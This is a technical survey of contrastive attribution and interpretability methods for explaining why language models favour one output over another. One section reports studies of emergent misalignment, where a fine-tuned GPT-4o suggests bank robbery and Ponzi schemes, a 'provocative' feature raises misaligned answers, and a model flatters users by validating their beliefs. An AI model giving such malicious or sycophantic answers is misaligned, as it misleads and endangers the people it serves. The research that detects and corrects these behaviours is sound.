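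"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" tests its methods on sentences where grammar determines which words are relevant evidence. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should give "teenagers" a high score. Across 12 sentence patterns and two models, contrastive scores matched the expected evidence better overall than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage usually grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word.

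The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 guesses in total about which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient × input and 65.6% with contrastive gradient × input. They were right 63.1% of the time with ordinary erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. Yin and Neubig report that the gains from contrast are statistically significant, but both are under two percentage points. When GPT-2 had favoured the wrong word, the students were right 52.3% of the time with either contrastive method, which is close to chance.

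Yin and Neubig also computed explanations for 10,000 foils per target and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. With "he" as the target, "she", "her", "herself" and "hers" were in the same group, although the words whose embeddings are closest to "she" include "he" and "they". So GPT-2 seems to use similar evidence against similar foils. The answer to "why coffee?" therefore depends on which alternative coffee is compared with.

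### From a change in the loss to a score

Yin and Neubig attribute the model's choice to input words. The OpenAI study *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) attributes it to sparse features in a middle layer, and its derivation starts from an ablation.

Let $L_C$ be the loss of a candidate $C$, which is its negative log probability, so a higher loss means a less likely candidate. Let $a_t$ be the activation at prefix token $t$, and $\bar{a}$ the average activation over a large set of prompts. A feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, here of length 1, and $a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how far the activation extends along it. Setting the feature to its average value changes the loss by

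$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} = L_C(a_t \cdot d_i \leftarrow \bar{a} \cdot d_i) - L_C(a_t \cdot d_i)$$

If changing a feature's value makes the candidate less likely, the feature's actual value supported it. This measurement is direct, but each feature needs its own run, and OpenAI's autoencoder typically has 2 million features.

A first-order approximation avoids these runs. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$. Its component along the feature, $g_t \cdot d_i$, is the slope of the loss in that direction. If the slope stays the same all the way to the average value, the change in the loss is the slope times the distance:

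$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} \approx (g_t \cdot d_i)(\bar{a} \cdot d_i - a_t \cdot d_i) = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big) = \delta_{i,t}$$

The attribution $\delta_{i,t}$ is thus the negative of the gradient times the amount by which the activation exceeds its average. One backward pass through the model gives $g_t$ at every prefix token, and computing each feature's attribution from it takes only a little more arithmetic.

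A feature's attribution is positive if the feature is above average and lowers the loss, or if it is below average and raises the loss. For example, a loss gradient of +0.4 and an activation 2 below average give an attribution of 0.8, because more of the feature would have hurt the candidate. A researcher who wants to steer with a feature that has a positive attribution needs to know which case applies.

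The next step is to average over the $T$ tokens of the prefix, which gives each feature one number, $\delta_i(C)$. (Positive and negative attributions at different tokens can cancel in this average.) The last step is to do the same for another candidate $C'$ after the same prefix, and subtract:

$$\delta_i(C) - \delta_i(C') = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[(g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'}) \cdot d_i\big]\big[(a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big]$$

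The candidates share the prefix activations, so the second bracket appears only once and only the gradients distinguish them. The activation still acts as a weight, so a feature at its average value gets zero however much the gradients differ. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also average the result over many pairs that show the same behaviour, which makes it depend less on particular prompts and wordings.

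For two single-token candidates, the subtraction gives an attribution of the logit difference. If we ignore layer normalisation, the two gradients at the branching position in the final residual stream differ by $u_{\text{tea}} - u_{\text{coffee}}$, the difference between the unembedding matrix's columns for "tea" and "coffee". In earlier layers, the gradients also depend on the computation between the feature and the output.

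For simplicity, the derivation uses the projection onto a feature's direction instead of the value that the autoencoder computes for the feature. Directions can overlap, so a strongly active feature can raise the projection onto a neighbouring feature's direction, and the neighbouring feature then gets credit too.

### A cause that both candidates share

Take "hot chocolate" and "tea" after the snow prefix, and two features at one prefix token. One stands for snowy weather and the other for a drink coming next. (The features and their numbers are made up.)

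| | Snowy weather | Drink next |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for "hot chocolate" | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Gradient for "tea" | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribution for "hot chocolate" | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Attribution for "tea" | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Difference | 0.6 | 0 |

For the weather feature and "hot chocolate", the calculation is −(−0.4) × (3 − 1) = 0.8. Setting the feature to its average would lower the log probability of "hot chocolate" by about 0.8 and that of "tea" by about 0.2. The probability of "hot chocolate" would fall from 0.09 to 0.04, and that of "tea" from 0.12 to 0.10. The feature therefore raised the probability of "hot chocolate" more than that of "tea", although "tea" was still more likely.

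Without the drink feature, both probabilities would fall by 70%, to about 0.03 and 0.04. The feature matters more to "hot chocolate" than the weather feature does, but its contrastive score is zero because it helped "tea" just as much. That score helps explain why the model preferred one drink to the other, but it hides the main reason the model mentioned hot chocolate at all. With a different foil, the score could be above zero. For example, if the foil were " the" and the drink feature's attribution for it were −0.4, the difference would be 1.6. It therefore seems wise to report both attributions along with their difference.

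The cancellation also depends on how researchers define the loss. If they divide it by the number of tokens, the gradients shrink by the same factor. Suppose "tea" has one token, its rival has three, and the gradient of the total loss with respect to the drink feature is −0.3 for both, so the feature's attributions cancel. Dividing by length gives gradients of −0.3 and −0.1 and attributions of 1.2 and 0.4, so the feature appears to favour "tea" by 0.8.

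The activations also differ within the candidates, so the formula doesn't simplify this way there. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over the prompt only, so their scores cover features present before either candidate began.

### OpenAI's test on misaligned answers

The OpenAI study built on work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, among other subjects. When they asked that model for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

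"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compares models before and after fine-tuning to find the features responsible for misalignment. The researchers ran the models on 44 prompts and ranked 2.1 million sparse features by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent. This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. Steering with the most effective one, named the "toxic persona" feature, could make the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

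But a feature's activation can rise without affecting the behaviour, and a feature that does affect it may rank too low for anyone to test it. The comparison also requires a closely related model that behaves well. Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the ranking with contrastive attribution, which needs only the misbehaving model. (Ranking by activation difference wouldn't work there, because every feature would score zero on the shared prompt.)

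Their first model had learned from inaccurate health information. They chose prompts that it sometimes gave aligned answers to and sometimes misaligned ones, and sampled 35 pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned. Then they took the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two kinds of answer. Many were obviously connected to misalignment. The vocabulary tokens closest to their directions included "outrage", "fraudulent", "satan" and "immoral". They steered with each feature by suppressing it in the misaligned model or adding it to a separate aligned model, and used GPT-5 to grade the new answers. They did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. The attribution list had more features that could move a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

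A second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers sampled 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate answers from it. Attribution again found more features that could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

The same feature came first on the attribution list in both cases. Steering with it also had the strongest effect of any feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The tokens closest to it included "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "revolt", and the texts that activated it most were long, emotionally charged political arguments. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. They were surprised that one feature affects two such different behaviours, and they say this deserves more study.

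The steering results are good evidence that the attribution list contains features that can change the behaviour. They don't show that attribution alone was responsible for the improvement, because that list came from comparing attributions between two answers from one model, while the other came from comparing activations between two models. Steering is also a test that somewhat favours attribution, since the gradient already estimates the effect of a small push along a feature. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the result unsurprising for a similar reason.

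It is less clear that the provocative feature explains the original answers. Steering with it produced aggressive text, often with violent or extreme rhetoric, which a grader would probably call misaligned, but the 35 sampled answers may have been misaligned without being so aggressive. Showing that the feature contributed to those answers would require ablating it on the same prompts.

### What could cause an answer and what did

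Attribution multiplies a feature's gradient by its activation, so it finds features that were active and could make the candidate more likely. Some researchers rank features by the gradient alone. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that this also finds features that were inactive but could make the candidate more likely if someone turned them up.

Suppose a "British setting" feature has a gradient of −2 for "tea" but stays at its average value after the snow prefix. Steering with the feature would make "tea" much more likely, so it would rank high by gradient. But its attribution is zero because the prefix didn't raise it above average. The gradient is a better guide for changing a model's behaviour, while attribution is better for explaining an output.

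For the same reason, they suggest computing attribution on-policy, meaning on answers the model itself sampled rather than text from a person or another model. The formula works on either. A researcher could supply "gravel" after "a cup of" and get a ranked list of features that raised its probability, although the model would almost never produce that word. Sampling ensures that there is an actual output to explain. They argue for this choice but didn't test it by comparing the two kinds of text.

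Even on-policy, the scores explain only the candidates' probabilities. In OpenAI's pairs, the model gave both answers to the same prompt, starting from the same activations. No feature of the prompt could explain why it gave one rather than the other on a particular run, because random sampling determined that.

### When the slope misleads

The approximation assumes a constant slope. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that it does badly when the gradient is taken on the flat part of a curve, such as the top of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Suppose a feature with an activation of 6 and an average of 0 affects the output through a sigmoid. Setting the feature to its average would lower the sigmoid from 0.998 to 0.500, a drop of 0.498. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimated drop is 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015, which is 3% of the actual drop.

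Integrated gradients address this by averaging the slope over several points between the two values, with one backward pass per point. In the example, five evenly spaced points that include the actual value raise the estimate to 0.35, and 30 points raise it to 0.47, close to the true 0.50.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs only one backward pass but changes the rules for computing gradients in it. For example, many models use SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a sigmoid of $x$. SiLU reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at $x = -1.28$. Its slope there is zero, so a gradient estimate would assign the input no effect. Relevance propagation holds the sigmoid factor fixed at 0.22, which makes the function linear. It then estimates that setting the input to zero would change the output by 0.28, which is exact in this case. Similar rules fix the attention weights and the scale factor in layer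 normalisation.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) puts these modified gradients into the attribution formula and compares the resulting estimates with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures the effect. The test used 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another, with the names swapped in the second version, and measured the logit difference between the names. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the patching results was 0.006 for plain gradients and 0.956 for relevance propagation. Relevance propagation also did better across the eight models tested, with the largest gains on MLP outputs and the residual stream. For sparse features involved in subject–verb agreement, it did about as well as integrated gradients with less computation.

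These results matter for the OpenAI study, which used the plain estimate. Steering can reveal features whose influence was overestimated, but not those whose influence was underestimated, because they never reach the top 100.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits each activation into parts, for example one per input token, and carries them forward through the layers without using gradients, keeping attention weights and MLP activations fixed. The parts add up exactly to the model's final vector, so multiplying each part by a token's unembedding column gives its contribution to that token's logit. The same split works for every single-token candidate, and subtracting one candidate's contributions from another's shows how much each part favored one over the other. In the paper's experiments, removing the input tokens with the highest scores lowered the probability of the correct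 answer more than it did with gradient × input or integrated gradients. When only the top tokens were kept, the methods did about equally well. Because the attention weights are fixed, the scores leave out any effect a token had by redirecting attention.

### Learning which parts to keep

The methods so far mostly score features one at a time, but the effects of several features don't always sum. If either of two features is enough to keep "hot chocolate" likely, removing only one changes little, so both look unimportant. Testing every combination of $n$ features would take $2^n$ runs. Mask learning instead trains weights that determine which parts of the model to keep, while the rest receive values from a run on a different prompt.

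Earlier mask methods usually required a separate training run for each number of parts to keep. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) trains a single ranking for all sizes. Every part of the model starts with a score of zero. At each step the program draws a random budget $k$ and adds a constant to all the scores so that their sigmoids, which serve as the mask weights, sum to $k$. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each part's output becomes a mixture of its own value, in proportion to its weight, and its value from the other prompt. The program then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Since every weight grows with the budget, each larger set contains the smaller ones.

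The method is closely related to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that, with ordinary gradient descent, the first training step gives on average a centred version of integrated gradients, with most weight on the middle of the path. Later steps can correct this estimate because they measure gradients while other parts are partly replaced.

They evaluated it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of model and task. Each item has two prompts with different answers. The faithfulness score measures how much of the logit difference between the answers remains when only the top-ranked parts keep their original values, averaged over many set sizes. A score of 1 means the full model's logit difference, and a random ranking gets about 0.25. Compactness measures how often the original answer still beats the other one, with extra weight on small sets.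 The table gives validation results for rankings of whole attention heads and MLP blocks:

| Method | Faithfulness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain first-order estimate | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Patching one part at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Relevance propagation that includes attention weights (AttnLRP) | 1.32 | 0.43 |
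| Older learned mask (DBM) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

On the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, a version that ranks the connections between parts scored 5.6 for faithfulness, and the runner-up scored 1.95. On sparse features in Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged about 5.8 over eight tasks, compared with 2.1 for the older mask and 1.2 for integrated gradients.

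A faithfulness score of 5.6 means that the reduced model favours the original answer several times as strongly as the full model does, which can happen when the mask removes parts that supported the rival. This is an overshoot if the goal is to explain why a model preferred "coffee" by exactly 0.693. Arora and colleagues introduced compactness because the logit difference has no upper limit and the faithfulness measure gives higher scores to large sets. In the table, their method beats integrated gradients on compactness by only 0.01, and for individual MLP neurons it falls slightly behind, at 0.56 against 0.60. Drawing small budgets more often raises its compactness to 0.62 but lowers faithfulness from 6.2 to 3.9.

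Relevance patching looks much worse in the benchmark than in the tests by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. On GPT-2 small, with the same kind of two-name sentences, it did no better than a random ranking. But their tests checked whether the estimates match the effects of single patches, while the benchmark checks whether the top-ranked parts work as a set. Even the method of actually patching one part at a time scored lower in the benchmark than integrated gradients.

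Matryoshka attribution isn't a direct replacement for the OpenAI method on a single pair of candidates, because it learns one ranking for a whole task. Training uses 500 examples for heads and MLP blocks and up to 5,000 steps for finer parts, and each example needs a second prompt with a different answer. The benchmark also scores one token against another, while OpenAI's pairs were whole answers. Arora and colleagues leave rankings for individual examples to future work. For now, integrated gradients are probably the safest choice for one prefix and two candidates, because they need no training and come close to the learned ranking on compactness.

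## At which layers and components does one candidate overtake another?

Attribution can rank the features that favoured "coffee" over "tea". To find where in the model "coffee" took the lead, which attribution doesn't show, researchers can check which candidate the vector at the branching position favours after each layer. They can also work out which attention heads and MLPs moved the vector towards that candidate. The three usual tools measure different things and can identify different layers on the same prompt.

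### Three ways to measure a lead

Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. Researchers apply the model's last layer normalisation to the vector after layer $\ell$ and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix:

$$z_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell) \cdot u_v$$

This gives a logit for every token at every layer, so researchers can see when "coffee" first passes "tea".

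Splitting the final logit difference shows which components created it. Layer normalisation divides the final residual-stream sum by its overall size, $\sigma$, which depends on all the components together. Researchers therefore hold $\sigma$ fixed at its value in the actual run. The difference then splits exactly into one term per component:

$$z_{\text{coffee}} - z_{\text{tea}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(h_0 + \sum_k (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)\Big) \cdot (u_{\text{coffee}} - u_{\text{tea}})$$

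Suppose a model has four layers and ends with the lead of 0.693 from the snow example. (The other numbers are made up. A positive number favours coffee.)

| After | Added to the lead | Running total | Size of the vector | Lead by projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Layer 1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Layer 2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 5 | −1.8 |
| Layer 3 | +1.8 | +0.9 | 8 | +1.1 |
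| Layer 4 | −0.207 | +0.693 | 10 | +0.693 |

Tea leads until layer 3, where coffee overtakes it. The running total divides by the final vector's size, 10, at every layer, while projection divides by the size of each layer's own vector, so projection shows tea ahead by 1.8 after layer 2 instead of 0.9. The two methods always agree on which candidate is ahead because each divides both candidates' logits by the same number at a given layer.

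We can split the +1.8 from layer 3 further, perhaps into 1.6 from one attention head and 0.2 from the rest of the layer. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) also divides each attention block's contribution among the positions it attended to, keeping the attention weights and normalisation fixed at their values from the run. For example, after "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. The method credits "report", the word that determines the verb. Since the vector at a position also contains information from earlier words, the method traces its contribution back to the input. In the paper's illustration, one vector adds 10 to a logit and another adds 4. A word that makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼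 = 6.

These terms measure only direct effects, meaning what a component writes into the final vector. If a head in layer 1 helps the layer-3 head find the word "snow", the layer-1 head's term does not include that contribution.

Activation patching includes such indirect effects. It needs a second prompt that favours the other candidate. Suppose "Because of the fog she ordered a cup of" favours tea by 1.2. The researcher runs the snow prompt but replaces the vector at the final "of" with the one from the fog prompt. If the researcher replaces it after layer 2, coffee may still win by 0.6, because the layer-3 head can still read from the position of "snow". After layer 3, the information from "snow" has already reached the final position, so replacing the vector there makes tea win.

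Patching after the last layer always reproduces the fog prompt's prediction, because the output depends only on the patched activation, so the interesting result is the earliest layer at which the winner changes. Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. Comparing the snow and fog prompts can show how the weather affected the choice of drink, but not why "a cup of" leads the model to predict a drink at all.

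### How a model picks a letter

Much of this work uses questions with labelled options, because researchers can move the correct answer from one letter to another without changing the question. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) examines Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and the instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 0724 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The paper uses HellaSwag, the exam-style benchmark MMLU and its own copying task, Colors. A Colors prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours, so the model only has to find the right letter.

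The patching experiment used two versions of each question, for example with the correct answer at A in one and at B in the other, and included only questions that the model got right in both versions. It then replaced the vector at the last position in one run with the vector from the other. Both versions require the same knowledge, so if the answer changes from A to B, the vector must carry information about the answer's place or letter.

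In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching changed the predicted letter from layer 24 onward. Patching earlier layers had no effect on the predicted letter on Colors, and patching layers 22 and 23 had only a small effect on HellaSwag. Vocabulary projection showed the change later, with the correct letter's logit and probability rising most at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a couple of layers to turn the information into a higher score for a token. If so, a researcher using projection alone would place the choice at too late a layer.

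Attention heads produced most of the difference between the answer letters' logits. MLP outputs at layer 29 raised the logits of all four letters by about the same amount, while attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between them. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on any letter, and a single head accounted for the patching effect at layer 24. Layer 31 raised the logits of all tokens without changing their probabilities. These results come from correct answers, so they don't show how a model arrives at a wrong letter.

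When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to Q, Z, R and X at layer 29, and Qwen did so at layer 23. Patching between a prompt with letters and one with the numbers 1 to 4, with the correct answer in the same position, also pointed to layer 29 in Olmo. One possible explanation, given in a footnote, is that layer 24 encodes the answer's position in the list and layer 29 encodes the label at that position.

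A model may also favor a label before it has selected an answer. At layer 20, Qwen favored A fairly strongly, perhaps because "A" is a common token, but from layer 22 onward it treated the letters roughly equally. GPT-2 had a worse bias. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that Li and Gao (2024) found it tended to answer A when the prompt had no worked examples, and that changing a single vector in an MLP substantially reduced the bias. Small edits may work because the gaps between letters are small in weaker models. Olmo's base version learned the Colors task between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, but the logit differences kept growing long after that.

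Moving the correct answer also lets a researcher measure such a bias. Suppose A's logit exceeds B's by 1.5 when A is correct and falls short by 0.9 when B is correct. Half the sum of 1.5 and −0.9 is 0.3, the constant bias towards A. Half their difference is 1.2, the part that depends on which answer is correct. The 0.3 could come from the letter A or from the first place in the list. To separate these, a researcher also has to change the labels, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did when they tested each question with three sets of labels and the correct answer in all four places.

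Later work mostly supports the idea of two steps. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes answering a multiple-choice question as a decision followed by binding, which connects the chosen answer to its symbol. It also discusses a hypothesis from a 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model by Lieberum and colleagues that the model finds the answer's place in the list and then looks up the symbol there.

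That study found "correct letter heads", which attend to the labels, and "content gatherers", which attend to the end of the correct answer's text. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports "decision heads" that attend mainly to the text of the options and so resemble the content gatherers. A head that changes the predicted letter may therefore help select the answer or only help produce the letter for an answer already selected.

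### French or Japanese?

When the candidates are letters, the right answer and its rival are both in the prompt. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies candidates that the model must generate itself. Llama-3 8B completes "The original language of *A Secret* was" with "French", but it answers "Japanese" if the irrelevant sentence "Honda Civic, produced by Honda." comes first.

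An answer counts as context-based if it is among the model's top three with the extra sentence but not among its top ten without it, and as query-based if it is in both lists. Across 39 types of factual question, the extra sentence changed 38.3% of Llama's answers, although its accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%.

Cheng and colleagues then applied vocabulary projection to 1,000 prompts where the context-based answer won and 1,000 where the query-based answer won. General words such as "languages" led in the early layers, and specific answers rose around the middle. Where the context-based answer won, it overtook the query-based one by layer 24 on average. They regard layers 17 to 24 as the decisive range. But individual prompts can differ a lot. In one example, "English" stayed on top until the MLP in the last layer replaced it with "Japanese".

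In the patching experiment, they added random noise to the embeddings of the context's subject and object, or to those of the question's subject. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much more each restoration helped one answer than the other. Information from the context reached the last position from layer 17 onward. The same routes appeared whichever answer won, but their strengths differed. When the context-based answer won, the largest restoration effect was 2.28 for the context route and 1.10 for the question route. When the question-based answer won, it was 1.25 for the context route and 1.37 for the question route.

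As a final test, they stopped the last position from attending to the context, or to the question, at layers 17 and 24. For comparison they did the same at pairs of randomly chosen layers. The table gives average probabilities in Llama:

| Winner | Answer | Before | Layers 17 and 24 | Two random lower layers | Two random higher layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-based | Context-based | 25.5% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 21.1% |
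| Context-based | Query-based | 8.6% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| Query-based | Query-based | 35.2% | 26.8% | 25.7% | 33.4% |
| Query-based | Context-based | 6.6% | 11.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% |

Blocking the context turned 465 of the 1,000 context-based answers into query-based ones, and blocking the question turned 225 of the 1,000 query-based answers into context-based ones. With layers chosen the same way, the counts were 437 and 232 for Mistral 7B, and 470 and 294 for Pythia 6.9B.

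The evidence that layers 17 and 24 matter is stronger for the rise in the rival's probability than for the fall in the query-based answer's. Blocking the question at random lower layers raised the rival's probability much less than blocking it at those two layers, but lowered the query-based answer's probability even more. Cheng and colleagues also found that irrelevant context changes the answers of Llama-3 70B about as often, but they didn't examine that model's internals.

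### When other components make up for the loss

In Llama, 407 of the 1,000 context-based answers stayed context-based after the blocking. This may be entirely because other layers could still read the context. But a more general problem with ablation is that later components can change what they do in response.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that, in factual recall, knocking out one attention layer made another contribute more. In the snow example, removing the head that added 1.6 should turn coffee's lead of 0.693 into a lead of 0.907 for tea. If the removal makes a later head add an extra 1.0 for coffee, coffee still wins by 0.093. The measured effect is then 0.6 instead of 1.6, so the head looks much less important than it was in the intact model.

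*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text and found such compensation in many later layers of several models. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that Rushing and Nanda attributed it partly to a few neurons that counteract erasure and partly to layer normalisation. Removing a component usually makes the vector smaller, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything left in the vector counts for more.

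*Every Ablation Is a Dose* disputes that this is repair. It found seven heads that act as counterweights on the two-name sentences about gifts, even in the intact model. Suppose a later head always responds to the layer-3 head's 1.6 by writing −1.0 against coffee. Removing the first head also removes the counterweight's response, so the lead falls by 0.6, as in the backup example. But here 0.6 is the head's correct net effect, and no component has taken over its job. Because the same measurement can fit either explanation, the study varies a component's "dose" instead of only switching it off. A standing counterweight should weaken in step with the dose, whereas a backup that reacts only to a failure shouldn't.

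Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Replacing an activation deletes information about the input, but it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Even a vector of zeros may do this. They instead search for the constant that does the least damage on average across the task. On the sentences about gifts, for the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as the average value, and 17.7% as much as values from random other prompts. A single ablation result is weak evidence of a head's importance if the result depends this much on the replacement.

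Researchers can check for compensation in several ways. They can compare a head's direct contribution in the intact model with the total effect of removing it, and record which later contributions change. They can remove a head together with its suspected backups. They can also start from a corrupted run and restore one activation, as Cheng and colleagues did. This can reveal a component that would have no effect if removed alone, because another component does the same job.

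In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct questions that named two countries and asked for the continent of the first or the second. They used the model's activations to fit a direction that distinguishes the two requests. Deleting that direction in late layers had little effect, so they checked whether the next layers were rebuilding it. They compared deleting it once, at layer 32, with deleting it again at every layer up to 36. Repeating the deletion reduced the correct answer's lead by only a further 0.21% of its original value, so rebuilding is unlikely to explain the small effect.

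The check covers only that direction, however. When they fitted a separate direction for each pair of countries, deleting it in the same layers reduced the lead by about 3.1 more than random changes did. (Those deletions were also about five times as large, so size may explain part of the difference.)

### Can the model still give either answer?

An edit that changes the winning candidate might do so by making the model retrieve a different fact, so the change doesn't show that the model had already retrieved both answers. Wei and colleagues designed a test for this with the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which has had no instruction training. The prompt named two countries, such as France and Germany, and asked for the capital of the first or the second, without mentioning either capital.

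They fitted linear readouts for the two countries, for each of the two capitals and for which country the question asked about. At layer 26 they changed only the part of the vector that encoded which country was asked about, giving it the value from the opposite question. The readouts for the countries and capitals moved no more than they did under random changes. The shift towards the other answer was larger than in every control on 37 of 40 questions in one test group and on all 44 in another.

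Wei and colleagues then copied the edited state into two continuations. At a later layer, they gave one the selection value for the first country and the other the selection value for the second, and changed nothing else. A question passed only if the two continuations produced the two different capitals, the changes exceeded the controls, and the readouts for the capitals stayed intact. In the first group, 25, 28 and 24 of 40 questions passed at layers 27, 28 and 29. In the second group, 34, 34 and 32 of 44 passed at the same layers. They had required a pass rate of at least 60% at three layers in both groups, and the lowest result, 24 of 40, was exactly 60%.

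An early edit gave the opposite result. Changing the representation of the word "first" or "second" in the first layer also changed the answer, but restoring the original selection at layers 15 to 19 recovered the original capital on at most 2 of 40 and 1 of 44 questions. This suggests the early edit affected which capital the model retrieved, while the edit at layer 26 affected which of two retrieved capitals it used.

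The result didn't carry over to instruction-tuned models. None of them got as far as the two continuations, because they failed the preliminary test. In that test, the edit had to change the selection and the answer while preserving the other readouts, on at least 60% of questions at three later layers:

| Model and task | Questions passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen, continents | At most 6 of 12 at any layer |
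| Qwen, capitals | No suitable layer for the edit |
| Llama, capitals | 14, 11 and 9 of 16 |
| Gemma, capitals, first test group | 32, 32 and 31 of 52 |
| Gemma, capitals, second test group | 31, 31 and 29 of 52 |

Gemma came close to the 32 of 52 needed at each layer. These models may choose between two retrieved answers in a way that linear readouts miss.

The effect also depended on the answer format. Wei and colleagues fitted another selection direction on prompts that supplied both answers, such as "Kenya has marker dax" and "China has marker fep", and tested it on questions about continents, where the model had to recall the answers. Of the three instruction-tuned models, only Qwen showed a stable effect, and only when the answers were adjectives such as "African", not continent names or made-up codes. Even then, deleting the direction reduced the correct answer's lead in average log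 probability per token by at most 0.11.

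## Do continuations that say the same thing come from the same computation?

An attribution computed for one wording may not hold for another with the same meaning. At the final "of" in the snow prefix, a feature's effect on "hot chocolate" is its effect on the token " hot", so its effect on "hot apple cider" is exactly the same. "Cocoa" names the same drink as "hot chocolate" but begins with a different token, so its attribution can differ.

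Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, studied how often answers with the same meaning have different attributions. They sampled hundreds of answers to the same question and grouped them by both meaning and attribution.

### Two vectors for every answer

Cho and colleagues took 300 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions. For each question, they sampled 500 different answers of at most 20 tokens from Qwen3-8B. They weighted each answer $n$ by $P_n$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

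The meaning vector $e_n$ comes from EmbeddingGemma, a second model that turns text into vectors. It processes the question and answer together. The researchers then average its activations over the answer's tokens and scale the result to length 1.

The attribution vector $a_n$ comes from Qwen itself, with the help of transcoders, each of which imitates one MLP by writing its output as a sum of a few active features:

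$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_f h_f(x)\, d_f + b$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $h_f$ is the activation of feature $f$, $d_f$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant vector. Cho and colleagues estimate how much each feature in the prefix affected each token of the answer, then average over the answer:

$$a_n[j] = \frac{1}{T_n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_n} h_j \cdot \frac{\partial \tilde{\ell}_t}{\partial h_j}$$

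The index $j$ stands for one feature at one layer and one prefix position, and $T_n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The term $\tilde{\ell}_t$ is the logit of the answer's $t$-th token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. As in OpenAI's method, the estimate is an activation times a gradient, but it uses the raw activation instead of the activation minus its average.

Subtracting the average logit gives different positions a common zero, which raw logits lack. The resulting score still isn't a log probability. If a feature raised the logit of " tea" by 1 and that of " coffee" by 3, the score for " tea" would rise by about 1, but the probability of " tea" would fall from 0.12 to 0.06.

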